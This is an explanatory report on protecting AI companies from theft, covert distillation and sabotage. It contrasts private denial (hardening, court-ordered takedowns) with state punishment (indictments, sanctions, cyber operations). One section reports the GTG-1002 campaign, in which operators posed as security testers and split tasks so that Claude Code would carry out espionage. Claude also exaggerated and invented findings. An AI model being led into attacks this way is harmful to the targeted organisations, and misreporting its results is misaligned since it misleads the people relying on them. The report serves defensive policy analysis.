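# Private denial and state punishment in deterring attacks on AI companies

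## Denial, punishment and who can do each

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them expect to end up worse off if they do it. In cyberspace, companies defend their own systems and cut off the people who attack them, while governments punish attackers afterwards through criminal charges, sanctions and sometimes cyber operations. The developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models ("AI companies" in this report) are private firms, so this division affects who can protect them against theft, copying and sabotage. Most of the relevant law and public cases are American.

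### Two ways to deter

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a Princeton research monograph of January 1959. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail or to require too many resources. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. Snyder was thinking about a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, against which ground troops who could hold territory provided denial and American nuclear weapons provided punishment. His later book, *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), tried to combine the theory of deterring an attack with the theory of fighting one off.

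Denial is the more credible threat, but punishment would hurt the attacker far more. A defender whose territory is under attack will very probably fight, so an attacker has little reason to doubt the threat of denial and can estimate its losses fairly well. It may doubt that punishment will ever come, because the punisher has to fear retaliation. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* draws this comparison from Snyder's 1959 monograph and notes his concession that no absolutely sharp line separates the two. A battle that stops an invasion also kills invaders. Disruption, which means taking away the accounts, servers or domains an attacker is using so that a campaign stops or slows, has a similar double effect, because the attack fails and the attacker also loses whatever it spent on the servers.

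Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which acts on its capability. If nobody outside a company knows about its excellent security, that security may well stop an intruder, but it will not have deterred anyone from trying.

His definition of deterrence was otherwise broad. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) opens by quoting a passage in which he allowed for promises of reward as well as threats, and wrote that deterrence "does not have to depend on military force". Joseph Nye, another American political scientist, applied the broad definition to cyberspace and counted four means of deterrence there: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Entanglement exists where attacker and victim depend on each other, so that a successful attack also hurts the attacker. If China blacked out the American power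 grid, for example, it would damage an economy with which it trades heavily. North Korea has few such ties, so entanglement hardly deters it. Norms work through reputation, because a state that does what most others condemn loses standing and influence even if nobody retaliates. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts worked on a norm against attacking certain civilian targets. A rule about targets is easier to state than a ban on cyber weapons, because the same program can serve a network administrator or an intruder.

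Some theorists object that counting entanglement and norms as "deterrence" stretches the word too far. Nye thought the dispute was mainly semantic, but there is also a practical difference. Someone can decide to increase denial or punishment, whereas trade ties and international norms take years to develop, and neither a company nor a ministry can produce them when an attack looks likely.

### The attacker's sum

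An attacker that weighs gains against costs is doing some version of this sum:

p × B − C − q × S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the value of the prize, C is the cost of attacking, q is the chance that someone traces the attempt and punishes it, and S is the size of the penalty. Denial lowers p or raises C, while punishment raises q or S.

Suppose B = 100, p = 0.5, C = 10, q = 0.1 and S = 50. The attacker's expected gain is 50 − 10 − 5 = 35. If better defences halve p, the gain falls to 25 − 10 − 5 = 10. If a government doubles q instead, the gain falls only to 50 − 10 − 10 = 30.

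These numbers are hypothetical. Denial looks more effective than punishment here because the example starts with a small q and a moderate S. With a penalty of 400, doubling q would reduce the result by 40, while halving p would still reduce it by 25. The example does show how severe a rare punishment must be to have much effect. To bring the original result down to zero through punishment alone, a government would need to raise the penalty from 50 to 400 at the same odds, or keep the penalty at 50 and raise the chance of imposing it to 80 per cent. Denial alone would have to reduce p to 0.15.

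The expected payoff at which an attacker is deterred depends on its alternatives, however, and is not necessarily zero. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) describes an aggressor that holds back only when its expected payoff from fighting is lower than its payoff from the status quo. Similarly, a hacker or a spy agency gives up an attack only when its expected payoff falls below the value of its alternatives. If a rival developer could gain 20 by putting the same effort into its own research, halving p would deter it by lowering the attack's expected payoff to 10, but doubling q would not be enough. If the rival expects to fall hopelessly behind without the attack, and values that outcome at −20, neither measure is enough. Japan's leaders chose war in 1941 under roughly this kind of pressure. They knew that attacking the United States was dangerous, but with an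 American embargo in force, the alternative looked worse to them. An attacker's alternatives can also include other victims, so hardening, which means making one's own systems harder to break into, copy from or damage, may send the attacker to a competitor that holds something similar.

The sum keeps p and q separate because an attacker can be punished and still keep what it gained. Yamashita reports an older formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which an attacker compares the cost and damage it would suffer, multiplied by the chance of retaliation, with the benefit, multiplied by the chance of no retaliation. Under George's formula, an attacker either suffers retaliation or gets the benefit, which suits an invasion better than a data theft. A hacker who copies a file can still have it when criminal charges come two years later.

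All the terms in the sum are the attacker's own estimates, which may be badly wrong, so a defender has to change what the attacker believes as well as what is true. The sum also covers only one attempt, and an attacker that fails but still expects a gain from the next try will probably try again. Four independent attempts with p = 0.25 have about a 68 per cent chance of at least one success. Defences that halve p therefore do not deter an attacker that still expects to do better by attacking than by choosing an alternative, though they may be worth having because they delay the attacker and use up its money.

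### Who controls which term

Private companies own most of the networks that attackers want to enter, at least in the United States, so they have most of the control over p and C. Governments have most of the control over q and S.

Rosenzweig, in *The Organization of the United States Government and Private Sector for Achieving Cyber Deterrence*, contrasts cyber deterrence with nuclear deterrence. The government normally sets the policy for both, but private firms run their own cyber defences, and a government's counter-attack may have to travel over their networks. He divides denial into three activities: detecting and blocking intrusions, building in enough spare capacity and repair capability that a successful attack does little harm, and checking that purchased hardware and software are free of foreign control. Civilians do much of this work. He defines punishment as retaliation by cyber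 or any other means, military or not.

A company can do a lot to change p and C by fixing known flaws, limiting what any one employee can access, and watching its network closely enough that an intruder has to work slowly. It cannot imprison anyone or freeze a foreign bank account, and American law generally forbids it from breaking into an attacker's machines. Governments can do all three, though researchers disagree about how much sanctions and indictments change behaviour.

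Each side has some influence over the other's terms. Private security firms trace attacks, and when they publish their findings, a government can accuse someone without exposing its own spies, which raises q. A government can help companies lower p by warning them about threats. After a 1998 presidential directive, the United States encouraged each industry to set up a centre for sharing such warnings. About a decade later, Rosenzweig wrote that these centres had connections to about 85 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure. He also recorded industry complaints that the government withheld information about cyber threats, often because it was classified.

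Military theory tends to overlook the problem that arises when one party controls denial and another controls punishment. In Nakao's model, a single defender divides one budget between the two. A defender much weaker than its opponent does best to spend everything on punishment, because a small army achieves almost nothing against a large one, while even a small capacity to inflict harm has some effect. A defender of roughly equal strength should spend everything on denial, and only a clearly stronger one should spend on both. The model concerns two states and their armed forces, so its results do not transfer directly to computer networks. Its assumption of a single budget also does not fit AI companies. A company that concludes it cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service cannot move its security budget into punishment. It has to persuade a government to act, and the government will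 have other things to consider.

### Attribution and credible threats

Before a government can punish an attacker, it has to establish who carried out the attack and on whose behalf, a process called attribution. Attackers make this difficult by routing traffic through servers in several countries, hiring outsiders, or planting clues that point to someone else. Even when investigators find the right computer, they may not know who gave the order. After hackers stole about 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

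The amount of proof needed depends on who must be convinced. A government considering retaliation wants high confidence, but it can draw on spies and intercepted messages as well as network traces. The attacker knows what it did and can only guess how well it has hidden it. The public may want to see evidence. In 2014 the US government blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures but at first gave few details of how it knew, and many technical experts doubted the claim. The doubts eased after the press reported that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the report also exposed a valuable source of intelligence.

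Denial does not depend on attribution, since a firewall can block an intruder whom nobody has identified. Entanglement does not either, because the side effects of an attack harm the attacker whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. Norms need some attribution, because nobody can shame an unknown offender.

Better tracing deters less when the government is unlikely to act on it. The term q is the chance that investigators identify the attacker multiplied by the chance that a government then acts on what they find. In the worked example, q is 0.1, which could reflect a 0.5 chance of identification and a 0.2 chance of action. Perfect attribution would raise q only to 0.2, and the attacker would still expect 30.

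A threat is credible if the attacker believes the government will carry it out. During the Cold War, Europeans wondered whether an American president would risk New York to save Berlin. Part of the answer, in Snyder's theory as Yamashita presents it, was to station American troops on the border as a tripwire. A Soviet advance would have killed some of them, which would have made an American response much more believable. The example also shows denial supporting punishment, since the same troops served both purposes. A threat made on behalf of a private company has a weakness like the one that worried the Europeans, because the company suffers the loss but the government risks retaliation if it responds.

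### What an AI company has to lose

The most obvious target at an AI company is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it. Research secrets, such as training methods and unpublished experimental results, can help a competitor build its own model. Access to a working model is also valuable, because an attacker can use it or collect its answers in bulk. The data centres where companies train and run models contain expensive equipment that an attacker could damage or switch off.

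Attacks on these assets can be divided into theft, distillation and sabotage, and the calculation differs for each. Theft here means copying the weights or research secrets, either by breaking in from outside or with an insider's help. The company still has its own copy and may not notice the theft for some time. Once the thief has the file, defences can no longer lower p, and punishment does not bring the file back. A threat of punishment can prevent the loss only if it deters the thief beforehand.

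Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this openly with their own models, for instance to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run. The dispute is about covert distillation that violates the provider's terms. It needs no break-in, because the copier can send questions through an account much as a paying customer would. Each batch of answers adds something to the new model, so a company that notices halfway through can still deny the copier the rest, which is rarely possible with a stolen file.

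Sabotage means damaging a model, its training or the data centre it depends on. A saboteur might slip corrupted material into the training data or cut the power to the data centre, and may steal nothing. For a state that wants to slow a competitor down, the prize B is the delay, so the defender can reduce the value of a successful attack with backups and quick repairs. Backups don't do this against theft, because a spare copy of the weights doesn't make the stolen ones less useful.

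## Hardening and disruption by companies

A company can harden its own machines without asking anyone. Disruption is harder because other firms own many of the accounts, servers and domains that attackers use, so the company needs those firms' cooperation or a court order.

Hardening is clearly denial. Disruption is too when it aims to make an attack fail, but it can also become punishment. One way to tell denial from punishment is to ask whether the measure would still be worth taking if the attacker had given up for good. Closing an account he will never use again would achieve nothing, but imprisoning him could still frighten others, and so, to a lesser degree, could publishing his name.

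### How a court-ordered takedown works

Companies have used the courts mainly against botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The infected machines regularly contact a command server for instructions, using a domain name or network address written into the malware, and a takedown breaks that connection.

Microsoft's disruption of the Rustock botnet began with a civil complaint against its operators in 2011. The botnet comprised roughly a million computers and at times sent 30 billion spam emails a day. Microsoft did not know who the operators were, and iTnews' *Microsoft passes Rustock evidence to FBI* reports 11 unnamed defendants. A plaintiff needs a legal injury of its own, and Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) explains that the company relied partly on the spammers' abuse of its trademarks.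 The drug maker Pfizer, the security firm FireEye and experts at the University of Washington gave the court declarations about the harm. Pfizer's was about the counterfeit medicines that Rustock's spam advertised.

The plaintiff next asks for an emergency order. The judge usually hears only the plaintiff (an *ex parte* hearing), because operators who knew about the case could move their servers before the ruling. Courts can rule quickly. In a 2014 case against No-IP, a provider of web addresses whose free domains criminals were abusing, Microsoft applied for a temporary restraining order on 19 June and received it on 26 June. The order gave Microsoft control over where 23 of No-IP's domains led.

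The method of seizure depends on how infected machines find the command server. If they look for a domain name, the domain's administrator can redirect it without touching the server. Rustock relied on fixed network addresses, so Microsoft's staff went with US Marshals to five hosting companies in seven American cities and removed servers, while internet providers cut off the addresses. Dutch police helped dismantle part of the command structure abroad, and China's computer emergency team helped block the registration of domains the operators could have used to regain control. Rustock went offline on 16 March 2011.

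The last technical step is to redirect the infected machines to a "sinkhole", a server run by the defenders that receives their connections but gives no criminal instructions. When the Polish emergency response team took over three domains belonging to one botnet in February 2013, 11,730 machines contacted its sinkhole, according to CERT Polska's *Citadel plitfi botnet report* (2013). Those connections show defenders which computers need cleaning, but the malware stays on each one until somebody removes it.

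On 13 September 2011 the judge in the Rustock case ruled that the botnet's domains and addresses would stay out of the operators' hands, for two years according to iTnews. Microsoft, which had also offered a bounty for the operators, then gave its evidence to the FBI, as it announced in *Rustock Civil Case Closed* (2011). The evidence could support a criminal case, in which a prosecutor could seek the prison sentences that were unavailable in the civil suit.

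### Citadel and the harm to bystanders

Microsoft's operation against Citadel in June 2013 was much larger. Citadel was malware that recorded what people typed, including their banking passwords. Microsoft estimated that it had infected about five million people's devices and caused about $500 million in losses. Microsoft sued in late May. A federal court in North Carolina authorised the company to cut the links between 1,462 botnets and the infected machines (Dice, *Microsoft, FBI take down Citadel botnet network*, 2013). On 5 June, Microsoft technicians and US Marshals seized servers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Microsoft and the FBI also worked with emergency teams and domain registrars in 87 countries to redirect domains (Lemos, *Microsoft, FBI Shutter Citadel Botnets Seeking to End $500M Crime Spree*, 2013).

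Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust* quotes a researcher who said that nearly 1,000 of the 4,000 domains Microsoft seized were already harmless because security researchers had sinkholed them. More than 300 belonged to one Swiss project, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites*. After the seizure, Shadowserver, a group that passes infection reports to network owners, could no longer report on machines connecting to those domains. The researcher had set up a registry so that others could check which domains were already under control.

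This is a predictable risk of hearing only one side, because the judge learns about third parties from the plaintiff. The researchers found out when their servers stopped receiving traffic. No-IP raised a related complaint a year later. Its representative told Krebs on Security (2014) that the company answered abuse reports within 24 hours, and a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike agreed that No-IP had always responded well to researchers and police.

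Besides redirecting traffic, Microsoft also reversed the malware's lists of blocked and permitted sites, so that infected computers could not reach the criminals' servers but could fetch antivirus updates, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Liberates More Than 1.2 Million PCs From Citadel Botnet*. The owners probably benefited, but Microsoft was now changing settings on the computers of people who were not parties to the lawsuit. Canada's spy service obtained a judge's warrant before it did something comparable. The Hacker News' *Canada’s Spy Agency Used First-of-Its-Kind Warrant to Clean Botnet-Infected Devices* (2026) reports that the warrant let the service alter and destroy botnet data on infected servers, home routers and other devices in Canada.

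### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. 1030). Its crimes include obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands without authorisation. The Act covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including foreign machines whose use affects American commerce. It exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

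Victims have no such exemption. A cyber lawyer writing for Mondaq (2026) notes that Congress has never created an exception allowing private parties to hack back, meaning to enter or damage an attacker's systems without government direction. The White House cyber strategy of March 2026 called for "unleashing" the private sector against hostile networks, but a strategy cannot amend a criminal statute. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 lets vetted companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but only under federal control.

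The legal boundary therefore depends on who has the right to authorise access to a particular computer. Four cases show how it works.

The Act allows a company to ban an attacker's accounts, because the company is only withdrawing permission to use its own machines. Such a ban is a form of denial. AI companies ban accounts for covert distillation on the same basis.

Seizing a domain by court order is also a lawful form of disruption. It does not require anyone to enter the attacker's server, because the registrar changes an entry in its own records and the infected machines then contact the sinkhole by themselves.

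A beacon in a decoy file is harder to classify. Suppose a company leaves a document called "training secrets" on its network, and the document loads a tiny image from the company's server whenever someone opens it. A thief who opens it at home reveals his network address, much as the reader of a marketing email does. The company has not searched the thief's computer, so it can reasonably argue that it has accessed nothing. A document that ran a program to list the thief's files and send them back would be very hard to defend. Either version does little to stop the theft. Its main value is in identifying the thief so that somebody else can punish him.

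Deleting stolen data from a foreign server is hacking back. The company may own the data, but it has no authority over the server, which might belong to a hospital that the thieves broke into first. The intrusion may also be illegal in the server's country. Its purpose is still denial, because the company wants to take the data away from the thief and would gain nothing by hurting him. The Act thus forbids some forms of denial but lets companies do mildly punitive things, such as publicly naming an attacker.

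### Google's disruption unit

Google announced in 2025 that it was starting a "disruption unit". Uren (2025), in *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife*, saw this as a sensible step towards private hacking with government approval. The unit Google formally launched on 23 March 2026 is more limited. Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026) reports that it will not break into adversaries' systems, and that Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, said it was not a "hacking back" initiative. The unit obtains court orders against attackers' infrastructure, publicly exposes hacking groups and changes Google's products to prevent further intrusions.

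Google's disruption unit appears to have carried out one of its first operations before its formal launch. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, then the largest residential proxy network in the world. Such networks sell access to ordinary people's internet connections, which makes an attacker's traffic seem to come from somebody's home. In one week that month Google saw more than 550 threat actors using IPIDEA, some with links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Uren (2026), in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal*, describes two lines of attack. Google got court orders against the domains that IPIDEA used to run its network and sell its services. It also analysed the code that IPIDEA paid app developers to include, found it in over 600 Android apps and more than 3,000 Windows programs, and shared the details with other platforms. To restore its business, IPIDEA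 would have needed both new domains and code that Google and the other platforms would not recognise.

This kind of power comes from owning systems that attackers use. Google can disable a malicious app on Android phones because it runs the phones' built-in security system. A hospital or a small software firm can improve its defences, but it has no comparable system that would let it disable attackers' tools.

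### Anthropic and GTG-1002

An AI company's own models are one such asset. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while the security catalogue MITRE ATT&CK describes the connection with China only as "likely".

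The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one type of task, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its output.

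Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations, shared information with the authorities, improved its detection systems and published its findings in November. The bans were a form of denial, and the notifications helped the victims defend themselves. By publishing, Anthropic also warned other defenders and blamed a state.

These measures came too late for some of the victims. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts could not remove those teams from a victim's network or take away the group's attack framework, which consisted mostly of freely available security tools. The group might have connected that framework to another company's model, and Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude.

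Publicity has not stopped attempts at misuse, either. A public malware catalogue lists 37 actor labels for a misuse report that Anthropic issued in September 2026. That count is weak evidence of whether attempts are rising or falling, because better detection would also produce more labels.

### Whether disruption is still denial

Researchers disagree about how to classify operations like these. *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (2021), by Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan, argues that models borrowed from nuclear deterrence, with its threats of punishment, fit cyberspace badly. It favours denial that includes better defences but centres on "counter-cyber operations", which target an adversary's ability to attack.

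Their reasoning draws on conventional war, where denial has always included destroying the enemy's forces as well as fortifying one's own positions. Serious hacking also requires forces, in the form of skilled staff, servers, and malware that loses much of its value once defenders recognise it. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has published samples of foreign malware so that others can block it. Attackers who expect to lose their tools this way have less reason to invest in them. The British defence think tank RUSI takes a similar position. It recommends that states' operations abroad prioritise gathering intelligence for denial and targeting the infrastructure that adversaries attack from, with selected private firms as partners.

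Borghard and Lonergan were advising a government that can lawfully break into foreign networks. A company can apply their idea only as far as contracts and courts allow. It can take away an attacker's domains and publish his malware so that defenders can recognize it, but it cannot wipe his development machines.

Eugenio Lilli, a political scientist at University College Dublin, classes much of the same activity as punishment. He describes four ways for companies to contribute to national deterrence. They can support denial by supplying secure products to the government and sharing information about threats. They can support punishment through attribution and "active cyber defence", which ranges from decoys and beacons to shutting down an attacker's servers. They can use entanglement, for instance by stopping supplies to a hostile country. And they can promote norms, for instance by funding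 organisations that campaign for rules of behaviour. As an example of active defence carried out jointly with the state, Lilli cites the work of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which ran the Rustock and Citadel takedowns.

The disagreement matters less than it seems. A takedown is mainly denial, since it works even when nobody knows the operators' names, though Lilli is right that it also hurts them. Google itself speaks of "imposing real costs" on attackers in its summary of the RSAC 2026 security conference (2026). But the harm is limited to what the attackers have to replace, while a government can add penalties beyond those losses.

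Companies contribute most directly to punishment through attribution. In June 2016 CrowdStrike publicly linked the break-in at the Democratic National Committee to Russian intelligence, and American officials later repeatedly pointed to the firm's analysis when asked for their evidence. According to Lilli, a firm may also rush to publish because publicity is good for business, or keep quiet about a government whose contracts it wants. It may even expose an operation run by its own side. The Russian firm Kaspersky reportedly exposed an American-led counterterrorism effort in 2018. Fear of fines and embarrassment also discourages companies from sharing information. A US government report of December 2019 called private participation in the federal sharing programme "minimal".

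Lilli does not expect deterrence to prevent every attack. He thinks it is worthwhile if it reduces their number and severity, and he leaves for future research the question of how to measure companies' contributions.

### Deterrence or delay

Published figures on takedowns mostly count infected machines. *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (eWeek, 2011) reports that, by Microsoft's count, the number of computers infected with Rustock fell by nearly half between March and early July 2011. That figure measures how quickly people cleaned their computers, not whether the operators gave up crime or started again with different malware.

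Rustock had survived an earlier disruption, in which internet providers cut off a host whose servers controlled it and four other large botnets (SiliconANGLE, 2011). By the end of 2010, it may have been sending 47.5 per cent of the world's spam, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Offering Bounty for Rustock Operators*. The 2011 operation was more thorough, since it took servers from several hosts at once and blocked domains that the operators might have used as a fallback. The difference between the two results suggests that a partial takedown disrupts a botnet only briefly, though the evidence comes from a single botnet.

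The reported figures for the Citadel operation are larger. RSA Conference's *How Microsoft, FS-ISAC, Agari took down the Citadel cybercrime ring* (2017), a set of slides by participants in the operation, claims that it disrupted 82 per cent of the botnet. A monthly series in the slides, without a stated unit, drops from 68 in June 2013 to 27 in July and 3 in August. These figures are the participants' own and stop after about two months. Jisc (2013), which runs the network for British universities, warned its members that reports of Citadel infections might fall simply because Microsoft had seized the sinkholes that produced those reports.

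Google's more recent experience shows how a criminal business adapts. Its action against IPIDEA was expected to remove more than nine million Android devices from the network. On 2 July 2026 Google (2026) acted against another proxy network, NetNut, and reported that it had learned since January that operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. In one week in June, Google had seen 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections. These groups were not necessarily former IPIDEA customers, but anyone who had lost access to IPIDEA could turn to NetNut. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected providers to have a lasting effect.

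None of these figures is a recovery time, and comparable data on ransomware groups are hard to find. *Civil Takedowns*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that disruptions are generally temporary and that attackers can rebuild relatively quickly, but it does not specify how long rebuilding takes.

Takedowns that only delay operators can still deter them if they happen often enough, so frequency can matter more than the damage done by any single takedown. In an invented example, a botnet earns its operators 10 a month, and rebuilding it after a takedown takes two months and costs 30. If defenders strike every two years, the operators earn for 22 months and clear 220 − 30 = 190 in each cycle. If defenders strike every six months, the operators clear only 40 − 30 = 10. At five months they make nothing, and would do better in almost any other business.

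Takedowns are rare. Uren noted in February 2026 that Google had conducted only a handful in its history and Microsoft several more. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote the CSIS commentary, says this is because each case is expensive to prepare from scratch, judges with different levels of technical knowledge are unpredictable, and one company pays while everyone benefits. The No-IP order took a week, but she told Uren that the legal process can take months. She proposes a specialised federal court with standard forms of evidence and a lower threshold for measures that a judge can easily reverse. This would make takedowns more frequent, but it would also increase the risk of accidents like the one with Citadel unless the court could hear from third parties quickly.

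The Citizen Lab's *Disrupting COLDRIVER* (2024) reports that in October 2024 Microsoft used a civil action against domains belonging to COLDRIVER, a group that several governments have attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service. Unlike criminals, a spy agency does not have to make a profit, so it can treat lost domains as an ordinary expense of its state budget. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* accordingly gives denial a larger role against non-state attackers than against major states. Lonergan (2022) summarises the view of Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett that states are in such constant contact in cyberspace that they should operate there continuously instead of trying to deter one another. The Stimson Center (2025), by contrast, considers defence and resilience essential but apparently insufficient by themselves, and argues that holding attackers accountable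 would add to deterrence.

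## Indictments, sanctions and offensive operations by governments

The United States can punish foreign hackers by charging them with crimes, freezing their assets, cutting their employers off from American technology or attacking their computers. Different officials control each measure, and the evidence they need ranges from an intelligence assessment to a case that could stand up in court.

### Criminal charges

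An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence in private. The jurors need only find probable cause that the suspect committed the crime, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. American courts do not start a criminal trial without the defendant, so prosecutors who charge a spy living in China or Russia will probably never have to meet the higher standard. They still avoid charges they could not prove in open court. An intelligence agency may therefore have to decide whether a case is worth exposing the source of its evidence.

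For someone American police cannot reach, the main penalty is losing the freedom to travel, because police in any country that extradites to the United States may detain him. *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) describes two people arrested abroad. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in April 2018, and an American jury later convicted him of trying to steal trade secrets from aviation companies. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman accused of trading on information stolen from US networks, in March 2021. His firm employed a former Russian military intelligence officer whom the FBI wanted for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Neither Xu Yanjun nor Klyushin was a state hacker, and Soesanto found that the state hackers under indictment had all avoided arrest. In July 2025, however, Italian police arrested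 Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of hacking for Shanghai's state security bureau.

The two convicted men, Klyushin and Xu Yanjun, received sentences of nine and twenty years, but the United States sent both home in prisoner exchanges in 2024. Washington had good reasons to want its own citizens back, but a hacker who expects his government to trade for him has less to fear from a long sentence.

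Indictments also help with attribution. Tonya Ugoretz of the FBI said that "nothing says attribution like an indictment". An indictment can set out names, dates, malware and victims in far more detail than a diplomatic statement, and the accused government has to respond to specific allegations. Even a case that never reaches trial can therefore help allies decide whether to join in punishing the attacker.

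### Sanctions and export restrictions

Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015, let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreigners responsible for serious cyber attacks, including thefts of trade secrets for commercial gain. It also covered companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets. In December 2016 Executive Order 13757 widened the list of punishable activities and named the first targets in an annex. The Treasury secretary decides whom to sanction after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state. No judge has to approve the decision beforehand, and the Treasury may rely on classified evidence that the target never sees.

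Americans may not do business with a sanctioned person, and many foreign banks also refuse to, because they need access to dollars. Sanctions can badly hurt a company that exports goods or borrows abroad, but a hacker on a government salary with no foreign bank account loses very little.

By 2022 the US Treasury had imposed cyber-related sanctions on nearly 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Soesanto sees no fall in hacking by any of the four countries. Hacking might have been worse without the sanctions, but a large effect would probably be visible. The British government, which has its own sanctions, conceded in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach to deterrence "does not yet seem to have fundamentally altered the risk calculus for attackers".

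The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports rather than money. It names foreign parties that cannot receive controlled American goods and technology without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy. A listing can cripple a firm that needs American technology, but it has no effect on one that does not.

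In October 2018 the Commerce Department put the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, on the ground that its new factory threatened American suppliers of military chips. Days later prosecutors announced charges that it had stolen designs from the American firm Micron. Jinhua lost the American equipment and engineers it needed to start production. In February 2024 a judge acquitted it of the theft, more than five years after the listing had done most of its damage. The low standard of evidence lets the government list a company quickly, but it also increases the risk of punishing a company for a theft that prosecutors can't prove.

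Economic penalties suit thefts that benefit a business. This helps explain why American officials have threatened such penalties over distillation. It also helps explain the October 2026 American sanctions on five entities linked to a former Google engineer, which China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported.

### Military and intelligence operations

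The president authorises US Cyber Command's operations or lets the defence secretary do so. These operations rely on intelligence rather than evidence fit for a court. Soesanto lists the publicly known cases. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command messaged Russian military intelligence operatives directly and temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit. In 2020 it sabotaged configuration files on the command servers of Trickbot, a large botnet. Its commander told the Senate that it had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. It also acted against Iranian targets in 2019 and a Russia-based ransomware group in 2021.

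Most of these operations were closer to denial than to punishment, because they were meant to stop a particular campaign. The messages to the Russian operatives came closest to a threat, because in them the United States told individuals that it knew who they were.

Martin Libicki's RAND monograph *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009) explains why cyber attacks are difficult to use as punishment. A cyber attack exploits a flaw in the target's system, and the target can usually fix the flaw once it knows about it. A government that demonstrates an attack may therefore be unable to repeat it, but if it keeps the attack secret, the adversary may not know what to fear. Lasting damage is also hard to achieve, and both the Internet Research Agency and Trickbot recovered.

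Exposing a group's tools can make it more capable. Between March and June 2019 somebody, possibly the CIA, leaked the source code and victim list of Oilrig, an Iranian hacking group. Oilrig began producing new malware in July. In May 2020 it became the first publicly known hacking group to use DNS-over-HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts a computer's requests for internet addresses. By July 2020 one of its tools could hide commands in images attached to emails. But the Chinese group APT3 disappeared after anonymous activists published details of the people and company behind it in 2017. Soesanto knows of no other group that exposure has shut down, and nobody knows why it worked on APT3.

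### The 2014 indictment and the Obama–Xi pledge

The best evidence that government threats can reduce hacking comes from the American campaign against Chinese commercial espionage. In May 2014 prosecutors in Pittsburgh announced the indictment of five officers in Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, the first American criminal case against hackers working for a foreign state. The victims included the nuclear firm Westinghouse, US Steel, the aluminium producer Alcoa and the steelworkers' union. Prosecutors said one officer stole designs for nuclear plant pipes while Westinghouse was building reactors with a Chinese state-owned company.

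China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the five officers has stood trial.

The executive order of April 2015 let the US government sanction companies that benefited from such thefts. In late August, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms. President Xi was due in Washington for a state visit a few weeks later, and sanctions just before it would have embarrassed him. He sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior security official, to negotiate. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The United States did not impose the sanctions.

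The pledge did not cover other kinds of spying. That summer the US government had disclosed the theft of 21.5 million people's records from its personnel office, which American officials blamed on China. The records were useful to a spy agency but not to a steel company, and the United States collects similar information about other countries. The United States said it did not engage in commercial spying itself, which made its demand that China stop easier to defend.

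In the attacker's sum, the sanctions threatened to reduce B, the value of the prize, as well as raise S. A stolen design is worth less to a company that can no longer sell the product to Americans or finance its factory in dollars. The officers who broke into the networks had no such business to lose, so the indictment and the sanctions put pressure on different people.

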